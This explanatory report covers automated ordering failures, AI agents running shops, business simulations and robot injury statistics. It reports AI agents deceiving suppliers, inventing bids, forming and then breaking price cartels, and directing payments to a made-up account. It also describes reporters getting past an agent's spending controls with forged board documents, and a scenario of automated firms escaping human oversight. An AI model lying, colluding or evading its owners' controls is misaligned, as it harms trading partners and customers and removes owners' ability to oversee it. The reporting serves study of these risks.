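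Averaging demand over a longer period makes orders steadier, but it also makes them slower to fall after a real collapse in demand. Steady orders aren't always cheaper. A shop that orders 20 chairs every week has no bullwhip effect, but it needs a large stock to cover busy weeks. Chen and Samroengraja (2004), in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, question whether dampening swings in orders always benefits a supply chain.

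### AI agents in the beer game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer distribution game, which dates from the 1960s. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players can't talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill, and the team tries to minimise its total cost. In the classic version, customers buy four units a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, and this one change makes many human teams panic and over-order.

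In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to LLM agents and compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Each model played the same 25-week game 30 times. The table gives the students' average cost as a range because it is calculated from the savings reported for GPT-5 mini (33%) and Qwen-3 4B (77%), which imply slightly different averages.

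| Who placed the orders | Average cost | Worst game | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams | about 5,900–6,900 | | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

All three models had lower average costs than the students, but in their worst games Llama and GPT-5 mini had higher costs than the average student team. A firm ordering real stock gets only one run, with its own money, so the worst result matters as much as the average. Older models had roughly twice the students' costs.

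The agents themselves caused the instability. Even when customers bought exactly four units every week, Qwen's orders differed from game to game, and the differences grew over time and were larger closer to the factory. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Asking the model 10 or even 100 times for each order and using the most common answer did not help. The researchers attribute the problem to the lack of a stable ordering policy, since the models overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected beer already on its way.

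The extra training used reinforcement learning on games with other patterns of demand. Training one shared model on experience from all four roles cut Qwen's average cost by about 40%, but training four separate models, each on its own role's costs, gave worse results than no training.

An older study, *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues, 2017), suggests why. It used Q-learning with a neural network to play one of the game's four roles. In the basic version, only the retailer pays for running out of stock, so a wholesaler trained only to minimize its own costs would learn to order nothing. The researchers therefore adjusted the player's reward to include the team's total costs.

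When the other three players followed the order-up-to rule, the learned player's team had costs about 2% higher than a team in which all four followed it. The learned player helped more when its partners were simulated with a formula for how people tend to order. A team of four such partners had costs of 45.1 per week. Replacing one of them with a player who followed the order-up-to rule lowered this to between 31.5 and 36.5, depending on the role, while replacing one with the learned player lowered it to between 6.6 and 35.1. But a team in which all four followed the order-up-to rule had costs of only 2.1, so there may be little for AI to improve in a market that behaves as expected.

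In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between an LLM agent's autonomy and cost in the beer game. More autonomy helped the players nearer the factory but harmed those nearer the customer.

Firms might use LLMs in place of human buyers when they test an ordering system. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested LLMs on nine published experiments about business decisions. The models mostly reproduced the average human biases but not the spread of human choices. A test with simulated buyers could therefore miss the rare, very large orders that leave a firm with too much stock.

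All of this evidence comes from simulations with one product and no bankruptcies. The LLMs' training data probably included descriptions of the beer game, which has been in textbooks for decades, so the LLMs may do worse with an unfamiliar product.

### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow runs a property website known for its automatic estimates of home values. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes, repaired them and resold them. To decide how much to offer, it used models trained on past sales to predict what each home would sell for months later.

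In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. In October Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later it closed its home-buying business and announced it would cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff.

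Zillow Group wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Zillow paused new contracts in October, but evidently still had to buy the homes it already had under contract.

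Moderate errors on individual homes were enough to produce a write-down this large. It averages about $31,000 per home across all 9,680 homes. Zillow was trying to sell around 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the average error was roughly 8% of a home's price.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found it too hard to forecast prices six months or more ahead. House prices had risen sharply during the pandemic but were now rising more slowly, so the models may have wrongly predicted that the boom would last.

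A model that prices homes can also lose money when its errors average out to zero, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose half its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If sellers accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the firm overpays by 3% on average. To detect this, the firm would have to test the model on the homes it bought, because the errors cancel out across all homes.

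The model was only part of the problem. People decided to buy more than three homes for every one they sold, without enough workers to repair them. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had also raised offers above the software's estimates to win more homes and catch up with a competitor. If so, some of the overpayment was deliberate. Barton blamed an unpredictable market, which is more comfortable for management than blaming its own growth targets. Fortune (2021) noted that the company had blamed labour shortages only two weeks earlier.

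Zillow Offers is the closest real case to the overproduction scenario, because a learned model helped set the prices and the firm ended up with thousands of homes it wanted to get rid of. Zillow stopped while it could still afford to, and it did not go bankrupt. It had $3.2 billion in cash and investments at the end of the quarter.

### Target Canada, 2013–2015

The US retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and sought protection from its creditors in January 2015. *What really happened to Target Canada?* (Canadian Grocer, 2016) reprints an investigation by the journalist Joe Castaldo, based on interviews with close to 30 former employees.

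Staff had to enter details of about 75,000 products into new software under severe time pressure. Some typed dimensions in inches instead of centimetres, or used the wrong currency. Investigators inside the company estimated that the data was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98–99% in the US. The software did not check entries for obvious mistakes until 2014.

The errors left warehouses overfull and store shelves empty. If the record listed ten boxes of 100 toothbrushes but the supplier sent four boxes of 250, the warehouse software could not process the delivery, and workers put it in a "problem area". The automatic system for refilling shelves needed the exact size of every product and shelf. It worked so badly in the first three stores that the head of Target Canada had it switched off, and staff checked the shelves by hand.

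Some analysts later switched off automatic replenishment for their own products. Managers judged them on how many of their products were in stock, and with the function off, the software did not report an item as missing. Head office therefore believed that stores were much better stocked than customers found them.

However, buyers, not software, made the initial decision to order too much. Target had bought a sophisticated forecasting program, but it needed years of sales history, which Target did not have in Canada. Buyers instead used optimistic projections from US headquarters, which treated the new stores like established American ones. Some also accepted suppliers' predictions that Target would sell twice as much as Zellers, the chain whose stores it was taking over.

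Those projections partly resulted from the company's expansion plan. Target had paid $1.8 billion for the Zellers leases and planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013, because it owed rent even on unopened stores. A former employee recalled that after such a commitment, "we have to assume sales will be good". Target lost $941 million in Canada in its first year, partly because it had to discount its excess stock. Customers also thought prices were too high, according to Geier (2014), and poor locations contributed too, according to Fortune (2015).

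By late 2014 the supply chain was working much better, but the customers had not come back. Target had spent $7 billion on the expansion and did not expect a profit until at least 2021. About 17,600 people lost their jobs. In this real insolvency, simpler automation made things worse, but human decisions about growth were probably the larger cause.

### Cisco, 2001

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had grown rapidly for a decade when demand collapsed at the end of the dot-com boom. In April 2001 Cisco said it expected to write off about $2.5 billion of excess inventory. eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001) reported that revenue had dropped 30% from the previous quarter. CNNMoney's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001) put the final charge at $2.2 billion, nearly half of that quarter's sales of $4.7 billion.

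Cisco's finance chief said that demand had been higher than expected for most of 2000. The firm had responded by committing to buy large quantities of parts in advance. Journalists later reported that customers facing long waits had ordered the same equipment from several suppliers, intending to cancel the extra orders. Cisco's forecasts counted these extra orders as real demand. Duplicate ordering of this kind is a common cause of the bullwhip effect, and a better average of past orders would not have corrected for it.

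Cisco was famous for its ordering software, which linked it closely to its manufacturers. The software could pass on orders quickly but could not predict which ones customers would cancel. Managers also did not plan for growth to stop. Some warning came in the six months to January 2001, when Cisco set aside $338 million for inventory it might not sell, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

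Cisco could absorb the mistake. It reported a net loss of $1.01 billion for the year on sales of $22.29 billion (Cisco, 2001). The software was simpler than today's AI systems, and it is hard to tell how much of the mistake was due to the software and how much to the managers who trusted its orders.

### Has an AI system bankrupted a firm this way?

No well-known bankruptcy has been traced mainly to an AI system that ordered or made too much. Zillow used a learned model but survived. Target Canada became insolvent, but it relied on conventional software and forecasts made by people. Knight Capital nearly went bankrupt because of software, but it was a trading firm and its program followed fixed rules. Each step of the furniture maker's story has a real or simulated precedent, but the full sequence remains hypothetical.

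Excess stock is more dangerous for a small firm than these examples suggest. Cisco and Zillow had billions of dollars to cover their losses, and Target's parent company survived the loss of its Canadian business. A furniture maker that borrows to buy timber might fail after one bad season.

### Caps, forecast tests and the decision to stop

A cap on purchases works whatever caused the error. It should cover everything the firm has in stock or on order, because a limit on single orders would not have stopped the furniture maker's system. Suppose the firm can afford to lose £300,000. Each chair costs £60 to make and would sell for £35 in a clearance sale, a loss of £25, so the firm can survive 12,000 unsold chairs. If managers think half the chairs might go unsold in a terrible summer, the cap should be 24,000.

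In the beer game, Long and colleagues capped the agents' total spending at twice customer demand. The cap lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, they report a 3% reduction in one part of the paper and 22% in another, where they also report that the cap lowered the cost of the worst game by 45%. Choosing the cap is harder outside a game, because a firm doesn't know the true demand. If the cap is too tight, the firm will miss sales when demand really has risen.

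A cap is also weaker if the program calculates it from the same data as the forecast. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* limits each order to average demand plus 1.645 times its usual variation. For the shop that sells 20 chairs a week with a variation of 4, the cap is about 27 chairs. After nine weeks of selling 20 chairs and one of selling 60, the same formula gives a cap of about 45. This still blocks an order for 76, but one week of unusually high sales has raised the cap that was meant to prevent overordering after such a week.

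A firm should test its forecasts as far ahead as it has to commit its money. A model that predicts next week's house prices well may be useless to a firm that will sell in six months. Errors that cancel out do little harm, but even small overestimates build up excess stock if they keep recurring. A standard check for this divides the running total of the errors by their average size. If a program forecasts 30 sales a week for five weeks and the shop sells 20 each week, the total error is 50 and the average error is 10, so the result is 5. Many firms investigate when the result reaches about 4.

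Checking forecasts takes time, and a fast-growing firm can buy more stock before it knows whether they were right. Zillow could check a price forecast only when it sold the home, and by then it had bought three more. A firm can avoid this by increasing its purchases only as its earlier forecasts are tested and prove accurate.

Someone at the firm also has to be willing to delay or stop a project. A month before Target's Canadian launch, senior staff warned that the stores might open with empty shelves, but nobody proposed a delay. One former employee said that no one wanted to be the person who called it a disaster. Zillow's managers did stop, shutting down a business they had spent three years building. It helps to agree in advance on a figure that triggers a pause, such as the total value of unsold stock, and to give the decision to someone whose bonus does not depend on growth. These safeguards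 matter even more for a shop run by an LLM agent, where there may be no employee who sees unsold stock building up.

Pausing an ordering system is harder than disconnecting a trading program, because a shop that stops ordering soon runs out of stock. The firm needs a fallback, such as repeating last month's orders for basic goods and having a person approve the rest. It also needs a record of who switched off what. Target Canada eventually built a tool that showed when automatic replenishment was off and whether there was a good reason. For some products, the company also stopped analysts from switching it off.

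## Businesses run by AI agents

An LLM agent that runs a whole shop decides what to sell, what to charge and which bills to pay, so the shop may have no employee whose job is to notice that the stock isn't selling. At Zillow and Target Canada, managers still decided how fast to grow. Since 2025, a few small trials have left nearly all of these decisions to an agent.

As in the Alpha Arena trading contest, software sends information to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as e-mailing a supplier or changing a price. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so after a few weeks the agent depends on its notes. If it doesn't look up the right note, it may contradict its earlier decisions.

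### Project Vend

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, answered customers' messages and paid Andon Labs by the hour to refill the fridge.

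Claudius lost money, and Anthropic's chart shows the shop's net worth falling from about $1,000 to less than $800. The steepest drop came from tungsten and other metal cubes. One employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It then announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

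Claudius had little opportunity to order too much. Its prompt included the storeroom's capacity, about 30 of each product, and an instruction not to order much more than that. Claudius could have ignored the instruction, but Andon Labs was secretly acting as the wholesaler and could have refused an absurd order.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in company offices. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) says that none of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent announced a "Happy Hour" with everything at $1. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent estimated that the Happy Hour orders had brought in $40 and would cost about $493,345 to fill. After someone questioned the finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and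 cancelled the orders. Software that rejected any sale below cost would have blocked the truck order, and also the credit sale if it counted credit at face value.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in its second phase. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Its stock records showed what it had paid for each item, and its prompts made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considers requiring these checks one of the most effective changes.

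A second agent, which acted as Claudius's chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius still had to go through a person to pay for anything.

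Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their own office. Futurism reported that the agent started with $1,000 and ruined itself financially by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. One reporter had shown it forged board documents that suspended the chief executive's power to approve spending. The reporters were trying to break the system, so their success is a poor guide to how often an ordinary shop would fail, although a shop open to the public will occasionally get customers like them.

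### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by an agent called Luna. Luna runs on Claude models and is unrelated to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models in the simulated share market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage. The founders did not expect the shop to make much money, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

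After five months, a little over $60,000 was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI itself had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The starting $100,000 and the revenue add up to $120,000, so the shop had apparently spent a little under $60,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI bill come to $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for wages, stock and renovation. Andon Labs presumably pays some of the bills separately, in which case the real loss is more than $40,000.

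Luna calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Its sales averaged roughly $130 a day.

Some of the agent's purchases look like a mild version of the furniture maker's problem. An employee quoted in Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) said it kept ordering candles in every size and scent. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. Each order was affordable, but nothing suggests that the agent compared its candle stock with its candle sales. The agent also priced a book that normally costs $25 at $48.

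The agent also lost track of its own rules. It had written an attendance policy when the shop opened, but it did not act until one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Andon Labs had to prompt it to look for the policy (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The agent then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out (News Anyway, 2026, *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores*). In July, when a newer model, Claude Fable 5, was running the shop, an employee opened it 91 minutes late, and the agent recorded this as "no issue".

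It is hard to tell how much of the loss is the agent's fault. New shops often lose money for months, and Andon Labs has no similar shop run by a human manager to compare it with. People also do more of the work than the publicity suggests. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes one clerk who told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store".

The $100,000 budget limits what the agent can lose, but if it borrows, it could lose more than its owner gave it. According to bzh.life, Luna had applied for credit.

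Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a café to run in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported on the café's first two weeks, which is too short to tell regular customers from curious visitors. More trials are likely. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to its agents, though so far it has a waiting list.

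### Vending-Bench

Researchers can run a simulated business many times, which they can't do with a real shop. The founders of Andon Labs, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, published a test called *Vending-Bench* in February 2025. In it, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock by e-mail, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

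The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and finished with $476. Every model had runs that went wrong, often after a small mistake about a delivery. In one run, the agent believed that its goods had arrived when they had not, and failed to stock the machine. It then decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow, and tried to report the $2 fee it was still being charged to the FBI.

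A business that fails like this goes bankrupt slowly. If the agent buys nothing, $500 covers 250 days of fees, so an owner who checked the accounts monthly would have plenty of time to step in. The Happy Hour agent took on commitments much faster.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. When the test appeared in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500. TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with $11,182, again starting from $500. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, a figure it calculated rather than measured from a person playing.

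As in the beer game, a good average can include a disastrous run. If four runs end with $14,000 and one ends with nothing, the average is $11,200.

Newer models have largely stopped letting a machine run out of stock, at least in simulation, since a score twenty times the starting balance would be almost impossible without steady sales. They are also better at selling items for more than they paid. Andon Market suggests that poor memory and odd purchases are still problems over months in a real shop.

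### Lies and price-fixing

The more capable models have also started to cheat in the simulations. Andon Labs found that several versions of Claude lied and sought power over competitors to make more money. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors and showed none of the other misconduct, but also made less money. The misconduct returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

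In July 2026 three models ran competing machines and could e-mail, trade with and pay one another. They knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which ones. All three were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 and made it the cheapest seller.

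TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers. In the simulated vending competition, Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both give Opus 5's result as $11,182, but TechFeed shows that this was its average when it played alone.

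Unlike the Q-learning programs in the simulated markets, these agents made explicit agreements by e-mail, so a real case would be much easier to prove. They may not do the same in a real business, however, because a model that recognises that it is in a game may treat bluffing as part of the game.

According to etailment, Petersson has pointed out that the more ruthless models made more profit in tests. If this is also true in real markets, firms that choose agents only by their profits will tend to choose ones that lie, and dishonest agents could become common even if no firm wants them.

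### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, applied this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies buy software to help managers, then let it replace them, including the chief executive. The most automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Builders, power companies and factories eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. People enjoy cheap goods at first, but the companies' boards gradually become unable to tell whether the companies still serve human needs. In the end, the web uses up land, water and air that people need to survive.

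Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell included the story in *TASRA* (2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies. They sort the risks by who is accountable and give the production web as an example of "diffusion of responsibility", in which many people help create a harmful technology and none is uniquely accountable for it.

The first step in the argument is that competition pushes businesses to automate. Suppose a factory where people approve contracts takes a day to answer an offer and charges £100, while an automated competitor answers in a minute and charges £90. Customers will move to the competitor, and the first factory must automate or shrink.

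A single factory also can't stop the process by itself. If its owners bring back human approval because they are worried about where the economy is heading, the factory loses its customers and the other businesses keep trading without it. All the owners might prefer that every factory kept people in charge, but each does better by automating, whatever the others do.

Responsibility is then spread so widely that there is nobody obvious to sue or regulate. Each firm contributes a small part of the harm, the software company did not decide what anyone would produce, and the customers only wanted lower prices. Critch adds that the order of events hardly matters, because the result is the same in another version of his story, where companies automate engineering before management. Making one firm or one AI system safe would therefore not prevent it.

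The first step does not yet hold for small shops. Andon Market spent about as much on AI as it earned from customers, and it still needed people to run the shop. A firm that copied it would be at a disadvantage against its competitors. This could change as AI becomes cheaper and better. A company that sells only software or advice could automate sooner because it has no shelves to stock.

The second step is convincing for a single firm but less convincing for a government, which can require every firm to keep the same safeguards, as US regulators did for brokers with the market access rule. But if a government acts alone, its firms are still exposed to foreign competitors. Critch also expects the law to be slow, because US competition policy focuses mainly on harm to consumers, and in his story consumers are getting cheap goods.

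Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of Critch's essay that the story seems to require AI systems that fail to serve their owners. Shareholders don't want to run out of drinkable water, so software that served them well would warn them and help them agree on limits. This objection is strong against the most extreme ending but weaker against milder harm, since shareholders have often failed to agree on limits to pollution they knew about.

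### Would bankruptcy stop the overproduction?

A firm that makes things nobody wants will run out of money. Target's Canadian business ended this way, and the furniture maker's would too. Bankruptcy would stop the firm from making more chairs, but only after it had wasted the timber and its lenders' money. By then, its suppliers may also have overproduced because of the bullwhip effect.

The reply assumes that a person must eventually want the goods. Suppose a mine, a power company and a machine maker each sell £100 million of goods a year to the other two and buy the same amount from them. All three can pay their bills indefinitely, even though nobody outside the group receives anything.

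In practice, the group also has to pay taxes and pay for things it can't make, such as land and labour. Without loans, it can get that money only by selling to outsiders. If these costs take £60 million of every £100 million of revenue, outsiders must buy at least £60 million of what the group sells. If automation reduces the costs to £5 million, outsiders need to buy only £5 million. The threat of bankruptcy therefore weakens as the firms need less from people.

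The firms' owners are people, and they can demand dividends. If they spend the dividends on food and holidays, firms have a reason to produce food and holidays. Production would drift far from human needs only if the owners kept reinvesting nearly all the profits or lost control of the firms. Christiano's objection also depends on whether owners stay in control, so this is probably the most important question to settle about the production web.

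Loans and subsidies can keep overproduction going for years, even when people are in charge. The European Community used to guarantee dairy farmers a minimum price and buy what they could not sell, and by the mid-1980s it was storing more than a million tonnes of butter. In Japan, banks kept lending to firms that could not repay them. The economists Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap estimated that about 30% of listed firms in the industries they studied depended on such support from banks in the early 2000s. Andon Market is subsidised on a tiny scale, and can keep selling candles at a loss for as long as Andon Labs finds the experiment useful.

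Bankruptcy also doesn't stop companies from profiting at outsiders' expense. If a factory saves £1 million a year by dumping waste that does £3 million of damage to its neighbours, its accounts show a profit. This is closest to the end of Critch's story, where the companies succeed and the harm comes from what they use up. Pollution taxes and lawsuits can shift the cost back to the factory, but someone has to work out who caused the damage, which is harder when responsibility is spread over hundreds of firms.

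### Evidence for the two scenarios

A handful of real trials have shown that an AI agent can run a small business badly, but in those trials people approved payments or covered the losses. Only arguments support the production web scenario. The butter and Japanese loan cases show that bankruptcy can fail to stop overproduction, but people rather than AI systems made those decisions.

A simulation could raise the grade by one step. Researchers could let LLM agents run all the firms in a model economy, with simulated households as customers and owners, and measure the share of output that the households use. The result would be informative if that share kept falling even though nobody had told the firms to grow for their own sake, and especially if it kept falling when the owners could demand dividends.

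The evidence would be stronger if a group of real firms let agents decide both what to buy and what to sell, and stayed solvent for years without subsidies or new loans while a shrinking share of their output reached people. A large volume of trade between firms would not be enough, because steelworks have always sold almost nothing to households. Statistical offices publish tables of how much each industry sells to every other, but these don't show whether a person or an agent placed the orders.

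## Injuries from industrial robots and automated plants

A factory robot can crush a worker in under a second, so its safeguards have to act without waiting for a person to decide. Most of the robots in the accident records were simpler machines that repeated programmed movements. Robots that learn their movements or take instructions from a language model are newer, and the evidence on them comes mostly from tests.

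### How a robot cell protects people

Plants usually prevent injuries by keeping people away from moving robots. A fence surrounds the robot, and its gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Where goods pass through the fence, a light curtain can stop the robot if a person breaks its beams. Both devices cause a protective stop, which is automatic, unlike an emergency stop, which someone triggers by pressing a red button.

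A stopped robot may still have power and may start again when a sensor reading changes. Anyone who enters its work area to clear a jam should therefore switch off the power and padlock the switch, a procedure called lockout. Some jobs, such as teaching the robot a new movement, need the power on. The robot then moves at no more than 25 centimetres a second, and only while the worker holds a switch half pressed. It stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder in fright.

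Some robots work without a fence. Limiting their force and speed can reduce the harm from a collision, but the harm also depends on what the robot is holding. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments by the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight arm held sharp tools such as a knife or screwdriver. With collision detection switched off, the tools went deep into soft tissue.

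The other approach, speed and separation monitoring, uses sensors to track how close people are. The robot slows down as someone approaches and stops before they can touch it.

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers all of these methods. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) describes the latest version as the first major revision since 2011. The 2011 version required only a few safety functions, such as stopping when a gate opens, while the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. IDEC, an industrial controls maker, says the standard now divides robots into two classes by force and speed, with stricter requirements for the more dangerous class. According to The Robot Report, the standard also includes rules for robots that share space with people, which used to be in a separate document. It also covers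 cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety.

### Calculating a safe distance

The robot must begin to stop before the worker gets too close. The minimum distance is how far the worker can walk before the robot is still, plus how far the robot can move in that time, plus margins for what the sensors may miss.

Suppose a robot is moving towards a worker at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes steadily and stops in another 0.3 seconds. The usual assumption is that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second.

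| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's travel while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Allowance for an outstretched arm | fixed | 0.85 |
| Possible error in the worker's position | assumed | 0.10 |
| Possible error in the robot's position | assumed | 0.02 |
| Total | | 1.86 |

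The largest part of the required separation distance is the allowance for a person's arm, because a scanner near the floor detects legs and the hand may be well ahead of them. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres a second and can then stop in 0.1 seconds, the required distance falls to about 1.33 metres, so the robot can keep working with people closer to it.

The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Someone who runs at 3 metres a second covers another 0.56 metres before the robot stops. A worn brake or a heavier load can also lengthen the stopping time, and the margins give no protection if the sensor doesn't detect the person.

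### Deaths and injuries in official records

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne works at NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute.

One study found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or crushed the worker. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the task was described, the worker was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

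The number of people who died inside a robot's safety enclosure is harder to determine. Ten descriptions of the deaths mention a robotic cell, cage or curtain, but some of the others may have left out this detail. A mention also doesn't show how the person got in or whether the safeguards were working.

The true number of deaths is probably higher than 41, because Layne's search could find only descriptions that used his keywords. EHS Today reported an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The two counts presumably used different definitions of a robot. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that injury records have no standard code for robots.

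Deaths stayed at about seven to nine in each five-year period, while the number of robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If US factories followed the same trend, the risk per robot fell considerably.

Other machines kill many more people than industrial robots do. The National Safety Council lists forklifts as the source of 84 US work deaths in 2024. The National Demolition Association's *For Your Information* (2026) reports 5,070 US work deaths of all kinds that year. But far more people work near forklifts than near robots, so these totals don't show which machine is more dangerous to a worker nearby.

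Nonfatal injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports sent to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of the accidents, which mainly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly broke bones in the legs and feet. The reports come only from states where OSHA itself enforces the rules, so they leave out Michigan, which ties with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count.

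Insurance claims also include minor injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved a week or less off work. About a fifth of all the claims came from overexertion, such as straining to lift robot parts. The reviewers could tell whether the robot was in a cage in only 486 cases. The robot was caged in 150 of those.

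Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards contributed. That is plausible, but factory employment there also fell by roughly 30%, and the study doesn't calculate injuries per worker or per robot. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, nearly all in manufacturing.

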